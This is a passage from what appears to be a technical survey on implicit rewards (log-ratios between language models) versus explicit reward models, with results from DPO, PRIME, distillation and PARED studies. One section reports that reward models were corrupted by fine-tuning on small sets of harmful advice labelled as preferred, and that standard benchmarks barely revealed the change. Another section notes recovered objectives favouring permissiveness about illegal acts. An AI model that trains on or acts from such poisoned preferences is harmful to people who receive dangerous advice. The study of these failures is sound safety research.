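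They attribute the length bias to labellers' preference for long answers, but it can arise without any labellers. At each position in a response, the log-ratio averaged over the policy's own next-token distribution is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow as the policy writes more. *LaSeR* (2025) shows this in a model trained by RL. Across 32 attempts at a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the cumulative log-ratio rose with the number of tokens. Wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones, so this score doesn't reliably indicate which solution is better.

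The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, after two rounds of each method.

| | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO model at the start | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Labels from asking the model to mark its own answers | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Much of the gain depended on the length penalty. One round on Zephyr without the penalty or the original pairs reached 13.3. The penalty alone raised this to 18.9, and adding the original pairs brought it to 19.0.

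Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with explicit reward models on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choices 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data, and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the lead over the model trained on more data is less certain. Chen and colleagues claim an advantage only for a model judging its own output, and accept that explicit reward models with plenty of data do better over a wider range of tasks. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

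### Step rewards from outcome labels

A program can often check the final answer to a math problem, but it can't easily identify the step where a solution went wrong. An *outcome reward model* scores the whole solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step. Process reward models give RL a more detailed signal, but their training labels take a lot of work to produce. Math-Shepherd, a well-known automatic method, labels a step by generating several continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 extra generations.

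Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that a model trained only on outcomes also yields step scores, provided that its reward is a log-ratio. Let y_≤t be the first t tokens of a response, and let q_t be the log-ratio of that prefix:

q_t = β log(π(y_≤t | x) / π_ref(y_≤t | x))

Their result is that

q_t = β log E[exp(r̂(x, y)/β)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward of the finished response and the average is over the ways in which the reference would complete the prefix. To see why, note that exp(r̂(x, y)/β) is just π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). Write z for the rest of the response after the prefix. Splitting both probabilities at that point turns the average into

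(π(y_≤t | x) / π_ref(y_≤t | x)) × Σ_z π_ref(z | x, y_≤t) × π(z | x, y_≤t) / π_ref(z | x, y_≤t)

The reference's probabilities cancel inside the sum, leaving the policy's probabilities for all possible endings. These add up to one, so only the ratio for the prefix remains.

So q_t is a soft average of the final rewards still possible, between their plain average and their maximum. In the Pluto example, the reference completes "No" correctly half the time. The two possible final rewards are 0.841 and −0.159, so their plain average is 0.341 and their soft average is 0.461. The reward for a step is the change in q_t over that step.

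*From r to Q* had derived similar token values for DPO. The derivation by Yuan and colleagues applies regardless of the loss used to train the model, because it is an identity that holds for any two language models. For the same reason, it can't show that the step scores track correct reasoning. The scores average the learned outcome reward over endings sampled from the reference model, so they inherit any errors in that reward.

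#### Results with best-of-N selection

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each, labelled by whether the final answer was right. They tried several losses, including DPO, KTO and *cross-entropy*, which treats σ(r̂) as the probability that a solution is correct and so needs no pairs. They then had three models generate 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used the reward to pick one from each set. They scored each solution by its worst step.

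| Reward | Trained on | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, DPO loss | Outcomes | 50.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | Outcomes | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO loss | Outcomes | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | Estimated step labels | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own log-probability | No reward training | 45.8 |

Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version for data collection and training. The accuracy gains were modest, and much of the performance did not require the reward training. The untrained model's log-probability (last row), with no reference subtracted, selected solutions about as well as the KTO reward. Dropping the reference from the DPO reward also did little harm. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already gives good steps high probability because Meta trained it on preferences, so subtracting its log-probability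 removes useful information.

The best scorers also became worse at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before this training, 25.8% after training with DPO, and 28.6% after training with cross-entropy. Only KTO, which produced the weakest scorer, improved the model slightly, to 46.6%. One likely reason for the declines is the small β of 0.05, at which a reward gap of 1 requires the odds between two solutions to change by a factor of e^20. Training can push probability away from wrong solutions without moving it to right ones. This result is encouraging for those who want to extract rewards, since a useful scorer doesn't have to be a useful policy.

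#### PRIME

A fixed process reward model is risky in RL because the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Updating an ordinary process reward model requires new step labels, but an implicit one needs only outcome labels, which an answer checker supplies throughout training. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, an RL method built on this idea.

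The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that in each round of PRIME, the policy generates several solutions to each problem and a checker marks the answers. PRIME updates the implicit reward model on these marks with the cross-entropy loss. It then adds the implicit rewards to the outcome rewards, compares each solution with the average of the others for the same problem, and updates the policy.

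Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and report an average gain of 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned version. The model card for the released model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, lists an average rise from 32.2 to 48.9. According to the card, Qwen used 618,000 examples to train a reward model for its own instruction-tuned model, whereas PRIME used none.

These figures measure the whole RL stage, which also used the checker's marks directly, so they don't isolate the value of the step rewards. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) repeats the comparison on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, where PRIME raised the average from 23.3 to 36.0. Its own method gained more, which it attributes to using a process reward model trained explicitly on step correctness, whereas PRIME's step scores are limited by the quality of a model learned during the run. Spreading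 one outcome over thousands of tokens also produces a noisy signal. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes token-level implicit rewards as fitting the training data well but often generalising poorly, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites tests by Lin and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards generalised worse to new data than explicit ones.

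### Distillation as reward maximisation

The methods so far train a log-ratio to use as a reward. *On-policy distillation* can instead get the log-ratio from existing models. A student model writes a response, a teacher model computes the probability of each token, and training reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The student thus gets feedback on every token it writes, including its mistakes.

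Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is the KL-regularised objective in disguise. Let π be the student and π_T the teacher. Reducing the divergence means maximising

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[log π_T(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

where the student writes the responses. Adding and subtracting log π_ref(y | x) inside the average gives

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[log(π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

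The first term is the average of the teacher's implicit reward, and the second is a KL penalty with β = 1. A student that imitates its teacher therefore maximises the teacher's log-ratio.

The reference in this equation can be any model, because it cancels. The same imitation therefore maximises a different reward for each choice of π_ref, and the equivalence gives no reason to single out one of them as the teacher's. The choice starts to matter when the two terms have different weights.

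#### Going beyond the teacher

Yang and colleagues multiply the first term by a factor λ, which has the same effect as setting β to 1/λ. The optimal student is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_T(y | x) (π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^(λ − 1)

With λ below 1, the student ends up between the reference and the teacher. With λ above 1, a method called ExOPD, the student continues past the teacher in the same direction. The formula has the same form as preference guidance for images, but here training builds the change into the student.

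This can help because a KL penalty may have limited how much the teacher improved. The optimal policy in the Pluto example gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.23. A student trained with that policy as its teacher and λ = 2 would reach 0.45, the same as if the original training had used half the penalty. However, λ amplifies everything in the log-ratio, including changes that had nothing to do with the reward.

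In practice, the update treats each token separately. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) gives the weight on the sampled token as

A_t = λ log(π_T(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)) − log(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t))

This shortcut leaves out the token's effect on what the student writes next. It is less crude than it looks, because an optimal teacher's log-ratio already includes how the token changes expected future reward.

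Yang and colleagues tested the method by distilling RL-trained versions of Qwen3-4B back into the original model. On four mathematics benchmarks, the original model averaged 15.4 and the mathematics teacher 46.0. Plain distillation reached 46.5, and ExOPD with λ = 1.25 reached 48.0 in 50 steps. Another 100 steps of RL raised the teacher's average only to 46.9. A single student distilled from the mathematics teacher and a coding teacher beat each in its own subject, averaging 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in coding against the teachers' 46.0 and 61.2. Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores, which they attributed to the student exploiting tokens with unusually large log-ratios.

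They also distilled a larger teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The default reference in this setup is the student's starting point, which mixes the effects of the teacher's RL with every other difference between the two models. Using the teacher's checkpoint from before RL instead gave better results but required running another large model.

#### Evidence against extrapolation

In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from ExOPD. They tested four teacher-student pairs with λ = 1.25, starting each student from its teacher's pre-RL checkpoint. The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

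| Starting model | Before distillation | RL-trained teacher | Plain distillation | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

ExOPD never matched the teacher, and on the last three models it left the student the same or worse. Plain distillation also harmed those three, so extrapolation can't be the only problem. RL had raised their teachers' scores by only 2.8 to 6.0 points, whereas the mathematics teacher in Yang and colleagues' experiments had gained 30.6. When RL improves a teacher so little, the log-ratio may contain little worth amplifying.

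Li and colleagues blame noise. Each update relies on one sampled token, and part of the variance grows with (λ − 1)² however close the student is to the teacher. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the variance at λ = 2 was 12.6 times that at λ = 1, but it was lowest near λ = 1.14. Their formula is quadratic in λ, so the variance at 1.28 should be about the same as at 1. Noise of this kind therefore doesn't explain the drop at 1.25.

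Their own method extrapolates the change RL made to the teacher's hidden states, rather than the teacher's log-ratio. It scored slightly above the teacher on all four pairs, though on three of them the margin was within the variation between runs. The change RL made may therefore be worth reusing even where the log-ratio measures it poorly.

### Direct-OPD: reusing a small model's RL

RL on a large model is expensive, so Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, runs RL on a small model and uses the resulting log-ratio to train a larger one. Let π_T0 and π_T be the small model before and after RL, and π_0 the large model at the start. The large model π maximises

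E[log(π_T(y | x) / π_T0(y | x))] − β′ KL(π ‖ π_0)

where β′ is its own KL coefficient. The optimum is

π(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) (π_T(y | x) / π_T0(y | x))^(1/β′)

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and RL raised the small model's probability of the right one from 0.1 to 0.3. A large model that starts at 0.6 would fall to 0.3 if it imitated the small one. Direct-OPD with β′ = 1 multiplies the large model's probability of the right answer by 3 and of the wrong answer by 7/9, then rescales them so they sum to 1, which raises the probability of the right answer to 0.85.

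Feng and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. RL had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family, scored 56.7%. Training the 7B model to imitate the smaller one lowered its score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. The same log-ratio raised Qwen3-4B's score from 72.5% to 77.6%.

They also ran RL on R1-Distill-7B directly. The model scored higher when they instead trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version for the same number of steps and transferred the result. On 32 GPUs, 1,500 steps took about 160 hours for the small model and 320 hours for the large one. The transfer added about 4 hours on 8 GPUs.

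#### The scale problem and the adaptive KL coefficient

Since two checkpoints don't reveal the scale of the original reward, no single β′ suits every pair. A β′ that suits one pair will let the student move too far with another pair whose log-ratio is large.

Feng and colleagues therefore adjust β′ after every batch. They compute the average log-ratio over the tokens to which the student assigns high probability. They raise β′ by 1% if this average is positive and lower it by 1% if it is negative, keeping β′ between 0.5 and 2.5. They reason that a positive average may lead the student to over-amplify the signal, while a negative one means that the student still assigns high probability to tokens that RL made less likely.

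A little algebra shows what this rule responds to. Averaged over all the student's tokens, the log-ratio at a given point in the text is

KL(π ‖ π_T0) − KL(π ‖ π_T)

which is positive when the student is closer to the small model after RL than to the small model before it. The rule thus tightens the penalty as the student approaches the trained version. It is a practical brake, and does not recover the missing scale.

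Some limit is necessary because a higher log-ratio did not reliably indicate a better student. In some settings, the runs with the highest log-ratios were less accurate on test problems. Similarly, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student, training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved it further in the direction that RL had moved the small model than training on responses of up to 2,000, but its accuracy was lower, at 45.6% against 48.8%. Feng and colleagues suggest that, late in a long response, the text no longer resembles anything the small model would write, so the small model's log-ratio there is large but unreliable.

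### Which log-ratios transfer

Wu and colleagues tried many pairs of models as sources of a log-ratio, a method they call any-to-any transfer, or A²-OPD. One model serves as the expert, another as the reference, and a third learns from their log-ratio while a KL penalty keeps it close to its own starting point. Pairs that differed by RL or supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.8 to 32.2 points. The four pairs that Wu and colleagues class as differing only in scale changed it by −1.0, 0.0, 3.4 and 8.2 points.

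Other differences between the model pairs complicate this contrast. The 8.2 came from comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, which differ in generation as well as size. The other scale pairs also had small gaps in ability, of 0.6 to 8.9 points, and across all the pairs the student's gain closely followed the gap between expert and reference (a correlation of 0.96). It is more informative to compare pairs that share Qwen3-1.7B as the reference. Ordinary Qwen3-4B is 8.9 points better than the reference, and the student gained 3.4, or 38% of the gap. The RL-trained Qwen3-4B is 35.8 points better, and the student gained 25.9, or 72%. Task-directed training therefore seems to transfer more efficiently, though the difference is smaller than the raw gains suggest.

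The gap in benchmark scores doesn't fully describe what a log-ratio contains. Wu and colleagues took two successive stretches of the same RL run, which improved the small model by 4.8 and 5.4 points. The log-ratios from those stretches raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.6 and 25.0 points. Qwen3-8B could hardly have gained 25 points from a 5-point improvement unless the signal drew out abilities the model already had.

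#### Students that don't benefit

The same signals often failed on models from the older Qwen2.5 generation. The table shows the change in average mathematics score when RL-trained Qwen3-4B is the expert.

| Reference | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.8 | −1.7 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +25.9 | −1.8 | −2.5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +6.7 | +2.3 | +5.8 |

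The distance between the student and the reference did not predict success. The student also does not need to be from the same model generation as the models that supply the signal, since a log-ratio from two Qwen2.5-based models gave Qwen3-8B its largest gain. In one failed case, the student improved on its training problems but stayed near zero on test problems, so it had followed the signal without generalizing.

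Wu and colleagues improved the failing students by switching to a Qwen2.5 reference, and conclude that the reference determines whether a student can use the signal. But the students' modest gains may have little to do with the log-ratio as a reward. If the reference is the same as the student's starting point, the two cancel and the method becomes plain distillation. The new reference, Qwen2.5-3B, is close to the Qwen2.5 students, so the switch moved them towards ordinary imitation of a much stronger expert.

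### When a log-ratio deserves to be called a reward

Mathematically, every log-ratio between two models is a reward for something, so calling one a reward is informative only if the term means more than that. A reasonable standard is that raising the log-ratio should bring a model closer to the goal of the training that produced the log-ratio. Log-ratios produced by RL and supervised fine-tuning usually have such a goal, whether or not anyone wrote down a reward, but a log-ratio between models that differ only in size does not, even when the larger model is better.

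A log-ratio can meet this standard for some outputs but not others. Feng and colleagues' small model gave useful guidance early in a response and apparently misleading guidance later. DICE had to correct for length before its labels were much use. It therefore makes more sense to call a log-ratio a reward for a particular range of outputs than to call it the reward a model has learned.

The clearest evidence that a log-ratio can act as a reward comes from R1-Distill-7B, a student that was already better than its teacher. Its score rose to 63.1%, whereas imitation led to about 50%. This kind of test is the most informative because copying a weaker teacher should make the student worse. If the student starts out weaker than the teacher, better scores after distillation are not enough evidence, because the student can improve by copying.

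## The view that the reward should be learned explicitly

Using a log-ratio as a reward requires the two models that define it. Supporters of explicit rewards want a reward that developers can build, test and reuse apart from any policy. The idea comes from inverse RL. In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise, can make a learned policy useless without affecting the reward. For language models, the closest equivalent is a change of base model. The old reward model can still score the new model's responses, even though the old policy is of little use.

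### What a separate reward model allows

An explicit reward model doesn't have to generate text, so developers can train it on responses from any mix of models without worrying about its own output. DPO can use the same data, but training on each pair also changes what the policy generates. For example, the models that were best at scoring responses in Yuan and colleagues' work became worse at solving problems.

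Developers can also test a reward model on labelled responses before any policy trains on it, and discard it if it does badly. With DPO, the policy has already learned any fault in the reward by the time developers can measure it.

Separate rewards are easy to combine. A developer with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety can train on r_help + w r_safe, and raise w if the policy is unsafe, without collecting new labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) traces this approach from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants to SteerLM, which splits quality into several adjustable attributes. In DPO, the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset.

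*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adds that reward models can filter out poor responses and guide the choice of prompts, and that optimising responses at inference time requires a reward model. The last claim is too strong if it means an explicit reward model, since Yuan and colleagues used implicit rewards to choose among 64 solutions. But computing an implicit reward requires running two language models, whereas an explicit reward model can be much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was. Supporters also argue that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one, and that explicit rewards rank unseen responses more accurately. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tries to explain this gap in accuracy.

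Learning a reward explicitly does not make it readable, so developers who want a readable reward have to design it that way. A typical reward model is a network with billions of weights that outputs a single score, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses DPO to train a second model to explain such scores.

### PARED: a small reward learned from demonstrations

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe a reward of this kind. Their method, PARED, needs examples of good responses but no preference labels. It reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the proportions of five automatically identified topics, and the length. A *discriminator*, a classifier that tells two sources apart, then learns to separate the demonstrations from the policy's own responses:

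D(x, y) = σ(w · P₂(φ(x, y)) + b)

Here φ(x, y) is the list of eight features, and P₂ adds their squares and pairwise products, for 44 terms in total. The discriminator learns only the weights w and the constant b. The reward is log D(x, y), so a response scores well if its features make it look like a demonstration.

This reward also contains a log-ratio. If the discriminator has enough data and no limit on its form, its optimal log-odds are log(q_demo/q_policy), where q_demo and q_policy are the probability densities of the features among demonstrations and policy responses. PARED compares distributions of eight features, whereas DPO uses the probability of the full text. PARED therefore cannot learn anything about the demonstrations that the features leave out.

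*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a reward with few features loses information because it cannot distinguish some responses that people can tell apart, but that adding features exposes more disagreement between people, which no single score can fit. A similar bound applies to DPO.

#### Reranking and reinforcement learning

For the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. On unseen prompts, the discriminators scored a random demonstration above a random GPT-OSS-20B response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

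Wiliński and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 responses to each prompt and compared the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the highest-scoring response 54.1% of the time for adults, which is within the margin of error of 50%, and 62.7% of the time for children. Choosing among one model's responses is a different task from telling GPT-5.1's writing from another model's, and the responses were also very similar to each other.

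The reward was more useful for RL. The table gives percentage win rates against the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, excluding ties. DPO used the demonstrations as preferred responses and the policy's own responses as rejected ones. The "simple average" row shows RL on the mean of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
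|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| RL, simple average | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| RL, PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

PARED's best result is 3.8 points above DPO's, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED raised the fine-tuned model's score from 57.9% to 65.5%.

Learning to weight the features made no difference when training started from the original model, but it made a large difference when training started from the fine-tuned model. The second result did not hold for a fine-tuned model from another family, Gemma 3-4B, with which the simple average reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%.

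#### Finding a fault in the weights

The best argument for PARED is a failed run in which Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once, froze it and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model against it. Average response length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually scored the model's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves.

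The weights explain why. For adults, they were +2.57 on length (in units of 2,048 tokens) and +2.75 on its square. Ignoring interactions with other features, increasing the length from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds, enough to raise D from 0.5 to 0.91.

Refitting the discriminator on the policy's latest responses kept the average length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Simply deleting the length feature worked almost as well, giving 83.7% with a frozen discriminator. A developer could have made that correction after reading two numbers, which is exactly the advantage that supporters of explicit rewards have in mind. (How far each kind of reward invites over-optimisation is a separate matter.)

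However, PARED is less transparent than its 44 weights suggest. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from Gemma 3-27B, a language model nine times the size of the Qwen policy. The weights show how much those scores count, but not why Gemma gave a response a particular score. The demonstrations also came from a language model, despite the paper's title. A single automatic judge produced all the win rates.

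### Recovering readable objectives after training

When nobody has built a readable reward, finding out what training encouraged takes much more work. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, propose a method called Obj-Disco. It requires several checkpoints from the training run and the reward for responses from each. It then builds a list of objectives, one at a time:

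1. From 100 random prompts, it picks the 25 on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the responses to these prompts changed between checkpoints and suggests objectives, each a phrase of at most ten words.
3. A second model scores responses on each suggestion, and a linear regression tests how well these scores, together with those for the existing objectives, predict the reward. The suggestion that reduces the error most goes forward.
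4. Obj-Disco keeps it only if different judge models give similar scores for it and the scores follow a regular trend over training.

To check the result, Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the recovered objectives and scored them with the original reward. These policies consistently earned more than 90% of the originally trained policy's reward.

The recovered objectives revealed differences that a single score would not show. A policy trained on one 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model learned to refuse unethical requests, while a policy trained on the 1-billion-parameter version learned to hedge and add disclaimers. In another test, where the reward model was supposed to measure helpfulness, Obj-Disco recovered objectives favoring specific practical advice (weight 0.35) and longer responses (0.27), but also "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts"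 (0.08).

The method did not reliably find misaligned objectives. Over 34 runs on that reward model, it reported one 58.8% of the time. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives found one 44.1% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asking a language model for the whole list at once never found one. People also had trouble recognising the objectives. Participants who saw examples chosen to illustrate an objective picked the right description out of four 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

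Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the model. They took a recovered list of objectives that included giving more detailed descriptions of illegal activity, replaced that objective with its opposite, and retrained the model on the edited list. Ten new runs of Obj-Disco found no misaligned objectives. Ten misses in a row would have been very unlikely if the problem had remained as easy to find as before.

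The contrast with PARED supports making rewards readable more than it supports making them explicit. Most of the rewards that Obj-Disco decomposed were explicit reward models, and they had to be decomposed because nobody could read them either. Obj-Disco could in principle decompose an implicit reward, since it only needs a number for each response. Chen and colleagues applied it to supervised fine-tuning, with the negative training loss as the reward, and recovered plausible objectives such as mathematical accuracy.

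### Extra computation and a second source of error

A separate reward model requires extra memory and computation. PARED's discriminator is tiny, but a 27-billion-parameter model has to score each response first.

The reward model also introduces its own errors, some of which come from the pretrained model it is built on rather than from the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success".

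To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points on the same preference pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. The two came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both. A policy trained by RLHF can therefore pick up one set of leanings from its own pretraining and another from its reward model's pretraining, whereas DPO starts from only one model.

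### Emergent misalignment in reward models

A scorer can also be corrupted. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data behaves badly well beyond that data. Earlier work had found this in language models, for example after training on insecure code. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash reported it in reward models.

Researchers started with two reward models that the developer Skywork had trained on 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful response was labeled "preferred". In one pair, a two-year-old has just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound response says a doctor needs to see her that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to hurry to hospital.

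Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same data, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the harmful responses alone. The table shows the percentage of 799 new pairs, covering eight kinds of advice, in which each model favoured the harmful response.

| Backbone and training data | Language model before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model before | Reward model after |
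|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 0.0 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, financial | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 91.5 |

The paper also gives 95.5 for the first reward model, but its results for the eight kinds of advice average 97.6. In a control, the Llama reward model learned to favour the politer response in 1,000 pairs of sound medical advice. It then favoured harmful advice in only 9.5% of pairs, so most of the effect came from the harmful content.

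The damage was limited, as the Llama reward models favoured the harmful answer only 17% and 37% of the time on pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

This result weakens the argument that developers can test a reward model before using it. On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, the corrupted Llama reward models lost only about five points overall and still beat the unmodified Qwen reward model. Their safety scores fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points. A careful developer might notice these drops but would be unlikely to infer a reversal of preferences from them.

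The internal changes may explain why so little data was enough. The hidden state at the last token determines the score, and fine-tuning made this state nearly identical for sound and harmful responses. In the Llama model, the angle between them fell from 27.6° to about 4°. The same happened in the politeness control. The harmful data then had to tilt the states by only a few degrees to reverse the ranking. DPO, by contrast, moved the two kinds of response further apart inside the language models. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the reversal depends on the smaller angle.

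#### Whether the language models' score is an implicit reward

The reward models were scored on their own output, but a language model has no such output, so Puri and Prakash used the average log-probability per token. A language model counted as favouring the harmful response y_c over the sound response y_r if

(1/|y_c|) log π(y_c | x) − (1/|y_r|) log π(y_r | x) > 0

This quantity has the form of SimPO's reward, although nobody trained these models with SimPO. It differs from the implicit reward that DPO trains because it leaves out the reference policy and divides by length. The "before" column shows the difference, since DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response before training.

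The choice of score could change the result. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and before DPO the language model gives the sound response a log-probability 0.5 higher per token. If DPO narrows this lead to 0.3, the implicit reward at β = 0.1 favours the harmful response by 0.1 × 200 × 0.2 = 4. By Puri and Prakash's measure, the model still favours the sound response. The implicit rewards of their DPO models could therefore be much more corrupted than the table suggests.

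The study shows that the same pairs changed the reward models' scores far more than they changed which responses were likely under the language models. The language models' own writing changed even less. The DPO models gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts at the open-ended questions, and the fine-tuned ones gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time. But Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against a corrupted reward model, so they did not measure the harm it would pass on to the policy. Both reward models came from one developer, and nearly every result comes from a single training run.

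### Inspecting and correcting an implicit reward

Defenders of implicit rewards can answer that a log-ratio is open to the same kind of inspection as an ordinary reward model. Christian and colleagues searched one for its highest- and lowest-scoring words, just as they had searched the explicit models. The raw log-ratio was little use, because it gave extreme scores to words that neither model would ever say. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

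½ (π₁(y | x) + π₂(y | x)) log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

With a Gemma model as π₁ and a Llama model as π₂, the best answer to the "greatest thing ever" question was "Freedom" and the worst, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". To check the method, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and this score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. The search covered only very short answers, but so did their search of the explicit reward models.

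Developers can also correct an implicit reward. DICE's developers offset their implicit reward's length bias with a penalty, much as PARED's developers could delete the length feature. They didn't need to know which weights caused the bias, only that the scores rose with length. The policy improved only after another round of DPO on the corrected labels, but a policy trained on a faulty explicit reward would also need more RL.

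A bias that nobody has thought to measure is harder to correct this way. PARED's developers could look through all 44 weights for one that seemed wrong, but a log-ratio has no such list, and neither do most explicit reward models.

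## Which reward ranks unseen responses better

Supporters of explicit reward models argue that these models rank unseen responses more accurately than implicit rewards do. To test this, researchers take labelled pairs of responses from outside the training data and count how often the chosen response gets the higher score. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so guessing gives 50%.

*In-distribution* test pairs come from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* pairs differ from it, for example in the subject of the prompts or the model that wrote the responses. Accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs matters whenever a reward scores a policy's new responses.

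### Lin and colleagues' comparison

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit reward models with DPO models trained from the same three language models. Each model was trained on either UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, or one of two datasets labelled by people, Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena conversations. The paper tests each model's reward on held-out pairs from the model's own training set and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three training sets.

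| Starting model | Explicit, in distribution | Implicit, in distribution | Explicit, out of distribution | Implicit, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the in-distribution experiments and more than 90% of the out-of-distribution ones. Across all the shifts that Lin and colleagues tried, the implicit reward was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

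The 90% figure seems to count averages over the five datasets, because the explicit reward model's lead was less consistent on individual datasets. In the detailed results for Gemma-2B, the implicit reward won 4 of the 15 out-of-distribution comparisons, though never by more than 1.3 points.

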